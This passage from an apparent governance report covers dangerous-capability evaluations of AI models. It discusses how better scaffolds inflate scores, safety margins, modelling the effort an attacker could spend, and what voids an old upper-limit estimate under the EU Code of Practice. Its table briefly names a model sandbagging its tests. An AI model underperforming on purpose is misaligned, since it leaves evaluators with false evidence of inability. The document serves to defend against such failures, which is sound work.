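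Reports on particular models are more specific. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed with the Code's requirements. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and "pass@5" scoring, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Pass@5 is closer to a misuser's situation than an average over single attempts, but it still depends on the scaffold.

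### Choosing a fixed margin

A developer could require every score to be well below the dangerous level. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) supports a large margin because it is hard to rule out that later scaffolds will make a model dangerous. A fixed margin is easy to apply and easy for outsiders to check.

It is hard to choose how large a margin to add to a test score to allow for untested scaffolds. A margin of 10 percentage points would have covered most of the known scaffold effects on coding tasks, but not the 36-point gain on CORE-Bench. The same margin also allows for a larger improvement in the odds of success when the score is very low than when it is near 50%. Going from 2% to 12% multiplies the odds by almost seven, while going from 50% to 60% multiplies them by only 1.5.

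Developers could set the size of a fixed margin from experience, by recording how far each released model's score rises above its score at release when it gets a better scaffold. The Code's reference to historical accuracy suggests this approach. But a margin based on a short record can be too small. On CORE-Bench, three earlier Claude models gained at most 18 points in Claude Code, and a margin of that size would have covered only half of Opus 4.5's gain.

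Even if the next gain comes from the same source as the earlier ones, it has a 25% chance of exceeding all of them when only three have been measured. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 measured gains, each from a separate advance, as with prediction intervals.

### Matching an attacker's effort

Matching a misuser's effort is more principled because it bases the test on what particular people could do, but that effort is hard to specify. Evaluators rarely know a misuser's budget or skill, and a test lasting a few weeks cannot reproduce years of work. The effort required also falls over time, since a scaffold that took a skilled team six months to build may later be free to download. Evaluators therefore have to consider what the public could build as well as what one attacker could.

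Evaluators can describe several levels of effort and publish a result for each. For example, the lowest level might be one person with public scaffolds and $1,000 of tokens, and the highest might be five engineers with six months and $1 million. A claim that the person at the lowest level could not score above 20% is specific enough for someone else to test. If the score stops rising as effort increases, the estimated upper limit becomes more believable, although a new idea could still raise the score suddenly.

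Evaluators can also give themselves advantages that a misuser would lack. For safeguard testing, Shah and colleagues suggest telling testers exactly how the safeguards work, or loosening them, to make up for a real attacker's extra effort. Evaluators testing for inability could similarly give the agent hints or complete the hardest step for it. If the agent still fails, that is stronger evidence of inability than a failure without help. If it succeeds, the evaluator learns which step is holding it back.

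### Retesting every new scaffold

Retesting replaces the extrapolation with a measurement. Its main drawback is the time it takes. At 20 business days per evaluation, one team could test about 12 scaffolds a year, far fewer than developers release. Retesting also can't cover a scaffold that a misuser keeps secret.

A developer can reduce the amount of retesting by starting with a short test and running the full evaluation only if something looks wrong. It can also skip scaffolds that are inside the tested range on the domain checklist and bring no gain on harmless tasks that need similar skills. These shortcuts make retesting practical, but skipping scaffolds this way will miss any that help only with the dangerous task.

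Retesting also helps only if the developer can act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict access to it or withdraw it. Once the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall every copy. Releasing weights therefore requires a larger safety margin.

For a model that the developer still controls, the three approaches work better together. The first test should match the effort of the most capable relevant misuser, and the margin should cover what better scaffolds could add before the next test. Regular retesting shortens that period, so the margin can be smaller and is easier to estimate. Without retesting, the margin has to cover every scaffold anyone may ever build, and no existing data can support an estimate of its size.

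### When an old estimate stops being valid

Under the Code, developers must state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their reasons for releasing a model. If one arises, they must update their report to the EU's AI Office. Other grounds for an update include "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute", material changes in how people use the model, and serious incidents. For their most capable models, developers must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

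The following list is a proposal that combines the Code's grounds with the causes of large scaffold effects. Any of these changes should void an old upper-limit estimate:

| Change | Why the estimate no longer holds |
|---|---|
| A new tool supplies something the tested agent lacked | It may remove the main obstacle to success |
| Token limits rise or prices fall | The same money buys longer runs or more attempts |
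| A new scaffold manages context, subagents or retries in an untested way | The old results do not show the effect of the change |
| Someone trains the model further | It is no longer the model that the evaluator tested |
| A better scaffold brings a large gain on related harmless tasks | The same gain may carry over to the dangerous task |
| Someone reports a genuine result above the limit | The claim is false |
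| An incident or near miss involves the dangerous ability | The tests may have missed something |
| The original test turns out to have a fault, or the model to have sandbagged | The low score may not reflect inability |

Falling prices for running an agent are easy to overlook because neither the model nor the scaffold changes. Suppose an agent succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt costs $10. A misuser with $10,000 can make 1,000 attempts and has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the price falls to $1, the misuser can make 10,000 attempts with the same money and is almost certain to succeed at least once.

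The Code treats a developer's own changes more strictly than other people's. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new assessment, it must finish that assessment before releasing the change. If an outsider publishes a better scaffold, the developer has a "reasonable time" after finding out to finish the assessment. People can use the scaffold during that time, so the margin has to account for the delay as well.

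To notice such changes, developers have to watch what others build. The Code's examples of monitoring include checking software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. A developer can decide beforehand what would count as a warning. Suppose a score of 50% is considered dangerous, the best tested configuration scored 30%, and the developer chooses to retest if any public scaffold raises the model's score on related harmless tasks by at least 10 points. A 12-point gain would not prove that the model was dangerous, but the developer should no longer rely on the old estimate. Until the new results arrive, the developer should treat the model's limit as unknown and, where it can, restrict access to the dangerous uses.
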